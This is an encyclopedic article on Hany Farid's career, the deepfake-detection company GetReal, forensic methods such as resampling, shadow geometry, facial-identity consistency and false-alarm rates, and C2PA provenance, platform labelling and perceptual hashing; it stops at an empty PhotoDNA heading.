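# Hany Farid: digital forensics, GetReal and the regulation of deepfakes

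## Farid's career and the founding of GetReal

Hany Farid is an American computer scientist who helped found digital forensics, here meaning the examination of images, audio and video for measurable traces of editing or synthesis. He is a professor at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire and the co-founder and chief science officer of GetReal Security, a company that sells software for detecting deepfakes. He was also on the Microsoft team that built PhotoDNA, a program that internet companies use to find known images of child sexual abuse.

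Outside computer science, people mostly know Farid as the person reporters call when they can't tell whether a picture is real. "When I need help I call Hany Farid," wrote Maiberg (2026) in *The Future of Deepfakes and the Decline of Reality (With Hany Farid)*. Maiberg's colleagues at the news site 404 Media have talked to him regularly since 2017. By 2018 he was also consulting for the Associated Press, Reuters, The New York Times and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. More recently, he consulted on footage from the war with Iran, which is the opening example in CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. In February 2026 a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. President Trump suggested at first that the missile might have been somebody else's, and Iran released the footage as evidence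 that it was American.

Farid testifies in court as an expert witness. In the Scientific American interview *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, he explained that when he tells a jury a recording is fake, he names the particular trace he looked for and says that he found it, and never relies on a computer's judgment alone. He has also testified to Congress, and he worked with the law professors Mary Anne Franks and Danielle Citron on early versions of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the US law on nonconsensual intimate imagery (sexual images of a person, real or AI-made, created or shared without consent). GetReal's press releases call him the foremost expert on deepfakes, which is marketing, but reporters with no evident stake in the company describe him in much the same words.

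### What a deepfake is

A deepfake is an image, recording or video that AI has made or altered, often to show a real person doing or saying something they never did. The word combines "deep learning", the technique behind the software, and "fake". It came from Reddit, where, according to *Using deepfakes for experiments in the social sciences*, a user of that name opened a forum at the end of 2017 and released the code, so that anyone with some patience could make their own deepfakes.

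Those users were making face swaps, videos in which one person's face replaces another's. In the early software, one neural network learned to reduce two people's faces to a shared code for pose and expression, and a separate network for each person learned to reconstruct that person's face from the code. When the second person's network was given the first person's code, it produced the second person's face with the first person's expressions. Newer versions are fast enough to run live during a video call.

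A lip sync changes only the mouth, which the software redraws to fit a new soundtrack. A single-photo avatar animates one still portrait with movements taken from a recording or a live performer, so a single picture online is enough to make someone a potential target. Voice-cloning software uses a sample of someone's speech to read out any text in that voice or to convert an impostor's voice as they talk. With text-to-video, the user types a description and a generator such as OpenAI's Sora produces the clip without any footage of the scene. Forgers freely combine these techniques, since a lip-synced politician needs a voice and an impostor on a video call may want both a face and a voice.

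What counts as a deepfake is partly a matter of convention. The survey *Deepfakes Generation and Detection* includes face swaps, animated expressions, generated audio and invented faces, but puts changes to a face's age, hair or skin in a separate class. The definition affects any estimate of how common deepfakes are. The same survey repeats an estimate that 40 to 50 percent of the images and videos people upload appear manipulated, a figure that includes retouched magazine covers. Farid's estimate, as CBS News reported it in October 2026, is about widely viewed content rather than uploads, and is that half of that content on the internet is fake.

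### Dartmouth, Berkeley and back

Farid was born in Mülheim, Germany, to Egyptian parents and grew up mostly in Rochester, New York. He took his first degree, in computer science and applied mathematics, at the University of Rochester in 1989, followed by a master's at the State University of New York at Albany and a doctorate in computer science at the University of Pennsylvania in 1997. He then spent two years as a postdoctoral fellow in brain and cognitive sciences at MIT. This was unusual training for a computer scientist, but it suited digital forensics, which depends on both how a camera forms an image and what human eyes fail to notice. Farid credits Dartmouth for hiring him in 1999 although he was not "a cookie-cutter computer scientist", according to Dartmouth's *Hany Farid to Receive McGuire Prize for Societal Impact*.

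At that time, people forged images by hand in Photoshop. Farid wanted to know whether an invisible edit might still leave traces a computer could measure, and he remembers the beginnings of the field as "my grad students and me messing around in Photoshop". He received a Sloan fellowship in 2002 and a Guggenheim fellowship in 2006. In 2016 he published *Photo Forensics*, which Dartmouth describes as the first comprehensive guide to authenticating digital images. In The Dartmouth's *Computer science professor Hany Farid to leave College for Berkeley*, Joseph Helble, then dean of Dartmouth's engineering school, called him one of the pioneers of digital forensics, if not the pioneer.

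In some of his best-known cases, Farid concluded that the picture was genuine. Conspiracy theorists had long claimed that someone fabricated a photograph of Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin, holding a rifle. Farid analysed its shadows and lighting in a series of papers from 2009 to 2015 and concluded that the photograph was almost certainly unaltered. When critics alleged that the World Press Photo of the Year for 2013 was a composite, he defended it and criticised the test they had relied on. Confirming that real images are genuine has since become more important, because deepfakes create what scholars call the liar's dividend, the advantage a liar gains when people can dismiss real evidence as a deepfake.

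Well before GetReal, Farid started Fourandsix Technologies with Kevin Connor, a former vice president at Adobe, the maker of Photoshop. Its first product, FourMatch, looked for signs of alteration in digital images and was used mainly to check photographs that lawyers wanted to submit as evidence. Truepic bought the company in the autumn of 2018, and Farid was advising Truepic early the next year. Unlike FourMatch, Truepic's app verifies a photograph at the moment someone takes it, so that later copies can be compared with the original.

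Farid moved to the University of California, Berkeley, in 2019 because his wife, the vision scientist Emily Cooper, had received an offer there. He held a joint appointment in computer science and the School of Information, and from 2021 he headed the school. In part of his research in these years, he measured how well ordinary people tell real recordings from AI-made ones, and found that most no longer can. By 2026 he had begun to fail his own tests. "I feel like I'm going blind," he told The New York Times, in a profile that PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) summarises. The PYMNTS headline somewhat overstates its story, in which Farid also tells a class that he remains confident in his abilities and that his trouble is the time each investigation takes.

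On 27 February 2026 Dartmouth gave Farid its McGuire Family Prize for Societal Impact, worth $100,000. Dartmouth's *Hany Farid Awarded McGuire Prize for Digital Forensics Work* reported that the college's president, Sian Leah Beilock, announced at the ceremony that he would return in July. Dartmouth's *Hany Farid* (2013), a faculty directory page updated in July 2026, now lists him as Donald Knuth Professor of Computation and Just Communities. Cooper moved with him, to a post in cognitive science. Many pages, including the Scientific American interview and GetReal's company biography, *Dr. Hany Farid*, are out of date and still place him at Berkeley.

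### From an informal service to a company

For years Farid had examined files for newsrooms and legal teams more or less informally, alongside his academic work. In 2022 he and Ted Schlein, a founder of the cybersecurity investment firm Ballistic Ventures, began to consider how to turn that investigative process into code. Farid's reason, as reported in TechCrunch's *Has GetReal cracked the code on AI deepfakes?* (2025), was that more people needed the analysis than he could serve alone. "Hany can't scale," said Matt Moynahan, GetReal's chief executive, so the company tried to build a "Hany service" in the cloud. Social media makes the shortage worse because posts spread faster than an examiner can carefully check them. Farid tells students that the half-life of an average post is under 90 seconds and that within 20 minutes "the whole ballgame's basically over".

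Sources disagree about when the company was founded. GetReal's timeline, *A world of digital integrity*, gives the date as 30 November 2022, with Ballistic as incubator. The public first heard of the company on 27 June 2024, when GetReal Labs (2024) announced its launch after two years of quiet development. Accounts that give 2024 as the founding year, including Dartmouth's, use the launch date. By March 2025 the firm was calling itself GetReal Security.

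Schlein first ran GetReal as interim chief executive. GetReal Labs (2024) announced Moynahan's appointment on 29 August 2024. He had previously been chief executive of the security companies OneSpan and Forcepoint, president of Arbor Networks, which defends networks against floods of hostile traffic, and president and chief executive of Veracode, which tests software for flaws. The company's release shows that he joined two months after the launch, although TechCrunch reported that he joined while GetReal was still in stealth.

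Ballistic led GetReal's $7 million seed round. In March 2025 the company raised another $17.5 million in a Series A led by the security investor Forgepoint Capital. Ballistic, Evolution Equity, K2 Access Fund, Cisco Investments, Capital One Ventures and In-Q-Tel, which TechCrunch describes as closely linked with the CIA, also took part. The customers named at the time were Visa and John Deere. Forgepoint's co-founder Alberto Yépez said that banks and other heavily regulated firms had already been asking for such a product, some because their boards had told them to find one after impostors posed as their chief executives.

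GetReal at first analysed files. Clients sent images, recordings or videos, and the company determined what it could about their authenticity. Then, Farid told Scientific American, impostors started appearing on Zoom and Teams calls, and the company had to analyse live streams as well. This change began before the launch. GetReal's *Deepfakes Are Evolving. This Company Wants to Catch Them All* (2024) reports that some Fortune 500 companies were already testing live-call detection, after scams in which fraudulent job applicants took a signing bonus and disappeared. Farid has been impersonated himself. A lawyer working with him on a sensitive case got a call about it from Farid's number, in Farid's voice. The lawyer grew suspicious and called back, and Farid knew nothing about the earlier call.

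The product has since moved further from forensics. In May 2026 GetReal Security (2026) added continuous identity verification to GetReal Protect, its software for Teams, Webex, Zoom and voice systems. Once a participant consents and enrols, the software compares the person on the call with the enrolled identity throughout each call. It alerts the security team if the face stops matching, the audio turns synthetic or it detects a face swap. Checking that a caller is the person who enrolled is probably more useful to an employer than checking whether a recording is fake. But it can't help verify a stranger's video of a missile strike, where nobody has enrolled, so the corporate business is diverging to some extent from the newsroom work for which Farid became known.

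GetReal is still a small company in late 2026. In April, *GetReal Security Platform*, a listing by the market research firm Gartner, put its workforce at 11 to 50 employees and its head office in Austin, Texas. The company had started in San Mateo, California. GetReal's May release names the same principal backers as the 2025 round. In July, GetReal Security (2026), with Moynahan still in charge, announced that Gartner had named it a "Market Shaper" among deepfake-detection startups and had placed it farthest along an axis for potential market disruption. Gartner's assessment concerns the company's prospects and does not measure how often its software is right. Gartner also attaches a notice that it endorses no vendor.

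### What Farid stands to gain

Farid earns money from detection. Since June 2023 he has also been a paid adviser to the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes provenance records. These are signed data attached to a file that show where it came from and how it was changed. Both sources of income are relevant to what he says about policy, including in *Mitigating the Harms of Manipulated Media*, his 2025 article in *PNAS Nexus*.

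The overlap is clearest in his warnings. If deepfakes are everywhere and people cannot recognise them, companies need a product like GetReal's, and the company uses this argument in its marketing. In its May release, GetReal cites losses to deepfakes of $1.6 billion in 2025, against $130 million for 2019 to 2023 combined, a comparison that leaves out 2024. Its own survey, which Biometric Update's *Deepfake wave breaking the digital dam* quotes, found that eight in ten organisations meet deepfakes or impersonation attempts at least occasionally. None of this makes the warnings false, but a seller's survey is weak evidence of the size of its own market. Farid's support for provenance records likewise suits Adobe. Wider liability for online platforms, which he also wants, could lead some of them to buy detection software.

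There is also a commercial reason for secrecy. Farid believes detection must be explainable, above all in court, but he told TechCrunch that some techniques from 20 years ago still work and declined to say which.

Some of his other positions conflict with these interests. He wants to target the payment systems that people use to make money from sexual deepfakes, and he names Visa, a customer of his company. He would hold the makers of generative tools, including Adobe, liable for harm their products do. He says that PhotoDNA, which did much for his reputation, cannot keep up with AI-generated sexual imagery because it matches known images, and an abuser can make a hundred new ones in half a minute. He advises families who fear voice-cloning scams to agree on a safe word, or to hang up and call back, which costs nothing and requires no software.

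## How Farid and GetReal detect fakes

Farid's methods are based on the assumption that people are poor at judging by eye whether a picture is real. Farid (2024), in *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*, summarised the experiments behind that assumption for a US Senate committee. Participants asked to sort real faces from AI-generated ones did no better than guessing, and in a second study participants who were trained first did only slightly better. Participants also mistook a cloned voice for the person it imitated 80 percent of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only 60 percent of the time. The 80 percent figure is more relevant to phone scams, because the victim is trying to work out who is calling and may not be thinking about AI. In Magnant's 2025 interview *Real or Fake*, Farid put accuracy on speech at around 65 percent,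 where guessing would give 50, and said he expected video to catch up within about a year and a half.

Those results are outdated because they come from older generators. By the spring of 2026, Farid was telling students that fakes from the war in Ukraine had been fairly easy to spot, that those from Gaza were much better, and that short AI clips from the Iran war were essentially indistinguishable from real footage. UCLA Faculty Association's *Fake?* (2026) reproduces this lecture from the New York Times profile. PYMNTS reported that he admitted in the same profile to failing his own tests. "Within a year or two, our whole visual system will be utterly useless," he says in another excerpt, in The Orcasonian's *In the age of A.I., Hany Farid is struggling*.

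Farid has trouble detecting fakes with software as well as by eye. He said that deepfakes now evade tools he created, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). This is compatible with his confidence that he can still solve almost any case given enough time, because an examiner whose first tool fails can try others that measure very different things.

### Pixels added by resizing

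One of the oldest tools detects resampling, the recalculation of pixels when someone resizes an image. Farid got the idea around 1999, while pasting a friend's face onto a photograph of the tennis player Andre Agassi as a joke. He told Magnant that he had to add some pixels to make the head a little bigger to fit the body, and realised that they could serve as evidence of the edit. He and Alin Popescu developed the idea into a test in a 2005 paper.

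To double the size of a row of pixels, simple software keeps the original pixels and fills each gap with the average of the pixels on either side. A row with brightness values 10, 20, 40 and 30 becomes 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 35, 30. Every second pixel (15, 30 and 35) is now exactly the average of its neighbours, but the original pixels between them are not. The 20, for example, sits between 15 and 30, which average 22.5. An ordinary scene would not produce this alternation, so if it appears in the head but not in the tennis court behind it, somebody probably enlarged the head.

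For a real photograph, the software has to estimate which pixels are new and what rule produced them. It measures how well each pixel's neighbours predict its value, then looks for errors that rise and fall at regular intervals.

A forger can defeat the test by shrinking the row again. Keeping every second pixel restores 10, 20, 40, 30 and removes the trace. Compression changes values slightly, so that a 15 might become a 14 or a 16. Statistical tests can still detect the pattern after a few such changes, but heavy compression can hide it. If the forger resizes the whole picture after pasting in the head, the background acquires a pattern as well. Even a clear trace proves only that someone resized something, which picture editors do every day for innocent reasons. An image that AI generates from scratch may contain no enlarged piece to find.

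### Shadows and vanishing points

Geometry holds up better under compression because the examiner measures the positions of things in the picture, not exact pixel values. Farid turned to the physics of scenes after the 2004 US presidential election, when a forger combined two photographs to put candidate John Kerry beside Jane Fonda at an anti-war protest. He reasoned that people taken from different photographs should show detectable differences in lighting, according to Longreads' note on Kai Kupferschmidt's profile of him for Science.

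Shadows allow a precise version of this test. Light travels in straight lines, so a point on a shadow, the point on the object that casts it and the light source all lie on one line. A camera without lens distortion keeps that line straight in the picture. The examiner draws a line from the tip of a post's shadow through the top of the post, then does the same for other objects. With a single light source, all the lines must meet at one point, which may lie far outside the frame. Two lines nearly always cross somewhere, so the test needs at least three. If two people's shadows point to one place and a third person's shadow points somewhere else, the third person probably came from another photograph.

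Parallel edges can be checked in a similar way. In a photograph, the edges of a straight road, or the tops and bottoms of a row of windows, converge on a single vanishing point when extended. If someone has pasted in a sign or building, or a generator has drawn one without consistent perspective, its edges can miss that point.

The test works only where the examiner can match points with confidence. A soft shadow has no clear tip, a wide lens bends lines near the edge of the frame, and a room with several lamps has several meeting points. A forger who builds the scene in 3D software gets correct shadows automatically, and an AI generator may get them right, or be off by less than the examiner's own error. A scene that passes could therefore still be fake, but a clear violation is strong evidence of a fake. Farid has done this so often that he now does it involuntarily. He told The New York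 Times that with every image, "I'm drawing lines for shadows and doing geometry in my head".

### Facial identity over time

Most detectors today use machine learning. Developers train a network on many real and fake videos and let it find the differences between them, which makes its decisions hard to explain and often makes it unreliable on fakes from unfamiliar software. Norman and Farid (2025), in *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies*, also trained a classifier, but on one property that a person can understand, namely how consistently a face looks like the same person from frame to frame.

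Their main data came from DeepSpeak, a dataset with 21.2 hours of real video of 219 people talking to their webcams and 26.8 hours of face swaps and lip syncs. They split it so that nobody appeared in both the training and test videos.

A face-recognition network called ArcFace first turns the face in each frame into a list of 512 numbers, and similar faces get similar lists. The detection software then compares every frame with every other frame. A video of N frames requires N(N−1)/2 comparisons, or about 12.5 million for a 166-second video of 5,000 frames. Each comparison gives a score from −1 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. In the paper's genuine videos, the scores cluster tightly around 0.9 and very few fall below 0.8. One of the face swaps has a second cluster around 0.7 to 0.8, which Norman and Farid suspect comes from frames where the face-swapping software handled a difficult pose,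 light or expression poorly. In other swaps the scores vary too little, probably because the face-swapping software fails to reproduce the complex movements of a real face.

Nine statistics, such as the mean, variance and skewness, describe the shape of this spread. A classifier built from many small decision trees uses them to label the video real or fake. The method needs no reference footage of the person, unlike earlier identity methods, which required a separate model for each person they protected.

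Accuracy depends heavily on whether the test videos resemble the training videos. FaceFusion, in the table, is a face-swapping program that can also work on live video.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FaceFusion | FaceFusion | 96.6% |
| FaceFusion | FaceFusion at a quarter of the resolution | 93.1% |
| FaceFusion | FaceFusion at three quarters of the bitrate | 71.6% |
| FaceFusion | Celeb-DF-v2, a different collection of fakes | 48.3% |
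| Celeb-DF-v2 | Celeb-DF-v2 | 99.1% |
| All of the above, plus live swaps and lip syncs | The same mixture | 94.9% |

The classifier did no better than chance on the unfamiliar collection. After training on that collection, it ranked second among 24 detection tools, so a high benchmark score may not predict how well a detector handles fakes from new software. Modestly reducing the bitrate, the amount of data per second of video, lowered the accuracy of the classifier trained on FaceFusion by 25 percentage points, about half the drop it showed on the unfamiliar collection. Norman and Farid list resilience to compression among the method's advantages, but their results support that only for a classifier trained on compressed video.

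The method works best on videos of at least a minute, and its accuracy fell to 89.5 percent on about 17 seconds of FaceFusion video. The test sets were small, most with fewer than 40 entries. On ten YouTube videos, half of them fake, the broadest model made one mistake, classifying a deepfake of Mark Zuckerberg as real. Norman and Farid had not tried the method on text-to-video generators such as Sora, and they expect software that models faces in 3D to preserve identity better. They also point out that a forger who knew about the test could adjust each frame until the spread looked natural.

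### Room acoustics and warped faces

GetReal tests sound and picture separately. For sound, Farid's team generates AI voices and records human ones, both in large numbers, and looks for patterns that separate them, concentrating on those that come from the physical process of recording. In IT Brew's *What Hany Farid knows about defending against deepfakes*, he put the question as "Is this a person in a physical, three-dimensional space talking?" A person's voice in a room changes as they move and as the sound reflects off surfaces, and it mixes with noise from outside. A cloned voice can sound fine to a listener but lack those variations.

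An attacker could presumably add some real acoustics to a cloned voice by playing it through a loudspeaker and recording it in a room. Noise suppression in call software could make a real speaker's voice seem fake by removing the room sound. Farid did not discuss either case in the interview.

To detect face swaps, GetReal looks for warping. The software has to fit a new face over a moving one and hide the movement underneath, which distorts the covered area. Farid says this step is visible in the open-source code that forgers use, so his team knows what distortion to expect. The test doesn't work if the forger uses different code that leaves no such distortion, or if a generator has produced the whole scene, because then there is no covered face. Farid has also helped develop a way to detect a speaker's pulse. Blood flowing in and out of the face changes its colour very slightly, and he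 can sometimes measure a real speaker's heartbeat where an avatar shows none. Norman and Farid include such physiological signals among the artefacts that newer generators may learn to avoid.

"There's no silver bullet," Farid told IT Brew, and GetReal runs many tests because each has weaknesses. He told Scientific American that the product analyses calls "with very high fidelity" but gave no error rate, so it is hard to say how often the combined tests are right. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, call detectors' performance on fakes from unfamiliar generators the field's central open challenge. They add that platforms re-encode uploads, which alters the traces detectors look for. Norman and Farid's table shows both problems.

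### Why false alarms matter most

A detector can miss a fake, or it can call a real recording fake, which is a false positive. Farid thinks the hardest part of the job is keeping false positives very low. He told Scientific American that people will ignore the software like "car alarms on the street" if it keeps flagging real colleagues as fake.

Because fakes are rare in most workplaces, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose a company has 10,000 calls, 10 of them fake, and a detector that catches 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 2 percent of genuine calls. It will flag about 10 fake calls and about 200 of the 9,990 genuine ones. Only about one alarm in 21 is real, so a security team that investigates them all will spend nearly all its time on genuine calls.

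Even a detector that caught every fake would raise 200 false alarms for 10 true ones. Cutting its false-positive rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent would leave about 10 of each. The problem is easy to miss in published results, because researchers usually test on collections in which fakes are common. In Norman and Farid's broadest test, about 95 percent of the videos the classifier flagged were fake. If the same classifier flagged 5 percent of genuine callers in the invented company, it would raise about 500 false alarms.

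A stricter threshold for calling something fake reduces false alarms but usually misses more fakes. A bank may prefer a few more false alarms to a large fraudulent transfer. For a newsroom, a false alarm can be very serious, because journalists may dismiss real evidence of a war crime.

### The missile video

In March 2026 Farid almost made that mistake when judging a video by eye. On a Sunday morning, journalists began sending him a video that appeared to show an American missile hitting the school in Iran. He had reviewed dozens of convincing AI videos of bombings and plane crashes in the days before, and he was "nearly certain" that this was another fake, according to Saslow's New York Times profile, *The World's Leading Deepfake Expert No Longer Trusts His Own Eyes*.

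Respekt's *Přední světový odborník na deepfake už nevěří vlastním očím* (2026), a Czech translation of the profile, describes how Farid checked a video of an explosion by slowing it down and going through it frame by frame. The camera shook as a phone would in an amateur's hands, and the geometry of the shadows was right. There was also a short delay between the impact and the sound of the explosion, consistent with the speed of sound, which a forger could add but might overlook. Sound travels about 340 metres per second, so a blast about 400 metres away should be heard a little over a second after it appears on screen.

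Farid also plotted the missile's path and found that it flew straight. This is harder to fake than it seems, because when a hand-held camera moves, everything in the picture shifts, and an added missile has to follow each shake exactly or its path will wobble against the background. He did this analysis for The Washington Post, whose report The Philadelphia Inquirer published as *Video appears to show U.S. Tomahawk hit naval base near Iranian school* (2026). The Post also consulted Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the State University of New York at Buffalo, who found no artefacts of AI generation.

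The Post also located the scene by matching a clinic's sign and gate and a small tower in the footage with online maps. The research group Bellingcat had located it first, and Michigan Public (2026) carried NPR's separate confirmation. Eight munitions experts told the Post that the missile appeared to be a Tomahawk. Of the countries fighting, only the United States was known to have Tomahawks. The Post's reporters concluded that this missile probably struck a building in the naval compound next to the school, while smoke was already rising from the area of the school. So the footage was real, but many people sharing it were probably wrong about what it showed, and they couldn't have learned that from digital forensics alone.

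All this work was on seven seconds of video, and more than a million people had seen it before Farid had finished checking it. In an older podcast, Should This Exist?'s *The deepfake detective*, he said his team might spend three hours on one image that a viewer judges in a fraction of a second, while people upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. A fake can do harm in much less than three hours. In 2023, according to one of his lecture slides, a false image of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly wiped more than $500 billion off the stock market. This is one reason he also supports provenance records, which can accompany a file and don't depend on an examiner checking it in time.

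Farid's analysis came too late for most of the video's first million viewers, but an analysis that takes a day is still useful in a dispute that lasts for months. President Trump had blamed Iran for the strike only the day before the video appeared, and the Post had published its verification by Monday. On Wednesday, Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, reported a Pentagon finding that an American targeting error had caused the strike. By July, according to Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be "AI"* (2026), the president had suggested that images of the destruction were AI-generated, an example of the liar's dividend.

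### Why live calls may be easier

Farid expects detectors to become reliable on live calls before they do on files. He admits that this sounds paradoxical, since a call leaves less time for analysis, but it also leaves the forger less time. Someone making a file can work on it all day and discard every bad attempt, while an impostor on a call has to produce 30 frames a second, or one about every 33 milliseconds. The detector can wait until it has many frames to analyze. Farid told Scientific American that five seconds gives him hundreds of frames, though at that rate it is closer to 150.

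Norman and Farid trained a classifier on live face swaps, and it reached 94.7 percent accuracy on them. With clips of about 17 seconds, its accuracy was 92.8 percent, higher than on the other kinds of face swap at that length. They didn't report results for five-second clips. A classifier trained on 166-second clips of all three kinds of swap reached only 85.6 percent on the live ones, so live swaps seem to leave distinct traces that a detector has to learn.

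The person on the other end of a call can also test the caller. IT Brew reports that some people in the industry recommend asking participants to hold a phone up to the camera to show the time and date. Farid advises employers who interview and hire remotely to check identity as well as look for deepfakes. He adds that the average forger uses off-the-shelf software, which makes detection easier. But call software lowers the bitrate when a connection is poor, and a cut of a quarter brought Norman and Farid's classifier down to 71.6 percent before they retrained it. A detector for calls has to handle these drops in bitrate without flagging honest employees who have poor connections.

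## Watermarks, provenance records and image matching

Forensic examination takes time and can be wrong, so Farid also backs tools that don't require anyone to judge an unknown file. Provenance records and watermarks let software look up where a file came from, and image matching lets it recognise copies of a picture that somebody has already identified as abusive.

### One photo's record

The main standard for provenance records is C2PA, named after the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Users see the records under the name Content Credentials. In The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes*, Farid describes three parts: metadata attached to the file, a hidden watermark in the content, and a fingerprint that can identify the content after someone strips the metadata.

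When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports C2PA, the camera computes a cryptographic hash of the image, a short code that changes completely if even one pixel changes. It puts this code in a record with the time and the camera model, then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, so a forger who alters the picture or the record will be caught unless he also has the secret key. An AI generator that supports C2PA signs a similar record saying that it made the picture.

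The photographer then crops and brightens the picture. The old code no longer matches the picture, so the editing software computes a new one, adds both edits to the record and signs it again. Captain Compliance's *How C2PA Rewires Trust* compares the result to a trail of receipts. A newspaper editor can trace the record back to the original exposure.

Many websites discard metadata when they process an upload, and a screenshot doesn't copy it. Before a picture is published, software can add a watermark, which hides an identification number in the picture as a pattern of pixel changes too small to see. It can also store the picture's fingerprint in a database beside the provenance record. Someone who later finds a copy without its metadata can recover the record by using software to read the number, or to compute the copy's fingerprint and search for a close match.

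### Where the record fails

Recovery works only if somebody embedded the watermark or stored the fingerprint in advance, and the person checking can access the right database. Heavy editing can damage a hidden watermark, and visible ones are easy to remove. In NewsGuard's *OpenAI's Sora*, testers removed the Sora logo from a video in about four minutes with a free online tool, but this is weak evidence about hidden watermarks.

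Forgers can also add marks. Goodman, Williams and Hendrix (2025), in *Synthetic Media Policy*, report from a meeting of experts that a skilled attacker can make an authentic image look synthetic or a synthetic one look authentic. A politician caught on camera could then point to an AI watermark on the real footage, which would support a false denial better than merely suggesting the footage might be fake.

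An intact provenance record shows which key signed the file and that nobody has changed the file since, but a caption can still misdescribe the picture. How reliable the credentials are depends largely on the honesty of whoever attaches them, according to a World Privacy Forum review covered by Fortune (2025). Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, warns of false confidence in content marked as genuine. Unmarked content can also gain credibility. Goodman and colleagues cite research on fact-checking labels, which found that readers may take unlabelled claims to be accurate.

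The largest gap is probably generators that don't mark their output. Someone who runs an open-source model at home can delete the code that adds the watermark. Farid made a similar point about safety restrictions to the Senate in 2024. He said Google and OpenAI had been fairly cautious with their image generators, but Stability AI had released its own with no restrictions, which left society "at the mercy of the lowest common denominator".

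He nonetheless wants the law to require all AI services to implement C2PA, a position that suits the Adobe-led group he advises for pay. The best argument for it is that marks are useful even if some fakes lack them. Most people use a few popular services, and if those marked everything, software could immediately identify much ordinary AI content, leaving examiners with fewer files. A missing mark would still not prove whether a file was real or AI-generated.

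Farid told the senators that provenance records are "not infallible", and he proposed further measures. A language model would check each prompt for requests for sexual images of real people, child abuse material or other illegal content. A second model that can interpret images would check the output, because an innocent-looking prompt can get past the first. He concedes that these filters can also fail, so he would have AI services verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Users would then know that they were not anonymous, and the services could help investigators. These measures would not stop someone running an open-source model at home, and Farid leaves such cases to legislation and lawsuits.

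### What platforms show

A provenance record is of little use to the public if the platform doesn't display it. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube to test whether the platforms would label them. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. Pinterest did best, labelling 55 percent. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. Farid said that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, said that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally.

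When The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight platforms, only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-generated. The disclosure was in a description that viewers had to open, according to the article text in the AI Incident Database.

By March 2026, when Indicator repeated its test with more than 200 items, every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. Some failures came from incompatible marks. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains that Meta's generator recorded the AI origin in a different metadata field from the C2PA records that OpenAI and Google use. Instagram recognised some images from Meta's generator as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. The test items were also easy cases, because Indicator used well-known generators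 and wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

Until the summer of 2026, marking was largely voluntary in Europe and California. Since 2 August, companies in the European Union that make or use AI have had to label content that looks authentic but isn't, according to *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026). Generators already on the market had a grace period, which ended on 2 December, to start marking their output in a form that software can read. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. California's law requires AI providers with at least a million users to offer the public a tool for detecting content made by their own systems.

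Early compliance in California was poor. In August 2026 Indicator looked for these tools at 13 companies, found them at six, and fooled all but one of those. The European rules come close to what Farid asked for in 2024, except that they don't insist on C2PA. Indicator says they require providers to make their content detectable in some way. A provider could therefore comply by using a mark that other companies' software doesn't look for, which is how Meta's images went unlabelled on LinkedIn.

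### Privacy and anonymity

A system that records where pictures come from can also expose the people who take them. *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, a report by the human rights group WITNESS, illustrates this with a hypothetical documentary filmmaker. Her editing software asks for her name when she installs it, and by default attaches her account details to everything she exports. Months later she films managers confronting workers who are organising, and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but the file still carries her name. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) reprints the story.

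WITNESS also warns that a government could require journalists to register before their work can carry verified credentials, and that this would need no change to the C2PA standard. Viewers may be exposed too, because checking a file's record can leave a trace of who checked it.

Neither WITNESS nor Techdirt concludes that provenance records should be abandoned. WITNESS supports transparency rules with built-in safeguards. A record can identify the camera or the generator without identifying its user. The filmmaker would have been safe if software left out identity unless the user added it. But better defaults would not help against a government that demands names.

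They also don't answer the objection to Farid's identity checks, which are meant to end anonymity. An AI company could store customers' names separately from their pictures and release the names only under a court order. But a satirist under an authoritarian government would still have to trust the company and the courts.

Labels also don't prevent the harm of sexual deepfakes, the abuse Farid worries about most. People who make them often label them as fake and post them on sites devoted to AI content, as Goodman and colleagues point out. The victim needs the image taken down and kept down, which is the purpose of image matching.

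### How perceptual hashing works

The fingerprint in C2PA is usually a perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses an image. The cryptographic hash in the signed record, by contrast, has to change completely after even the smallest edit.

A simple version records only whether brightness rises or falls from one pixel to the next, writing 1 for a rise and 0 for a fall. A row of nine pixels with values 40, 70, 68, 90, 120, 110, 80, 100 and 130 gives 10110011. If someone brightens and recompresses the picture, the row might become 50, 78, 79, 99, 131, 119, 92, 109 and 141. All nine values have changed, but the new code, 11110011, differs from the original in only one place. An unrelated row of 90, 60, 70, 95, 80, 50, 65, 40 and 55 gives 01100101, which differs from the original in five places.

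If the software accepts up to two differences, it will match the altered copy and reject the unrelated row. But 37 of the 256 possible eight-digit codes are that close to the original, so about one random code in seven would match by accident. Real systems use much longer codes to make accidental matches rare. Their designers still have to choose a threshold, and a looser one catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures.

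### PhotoDNA

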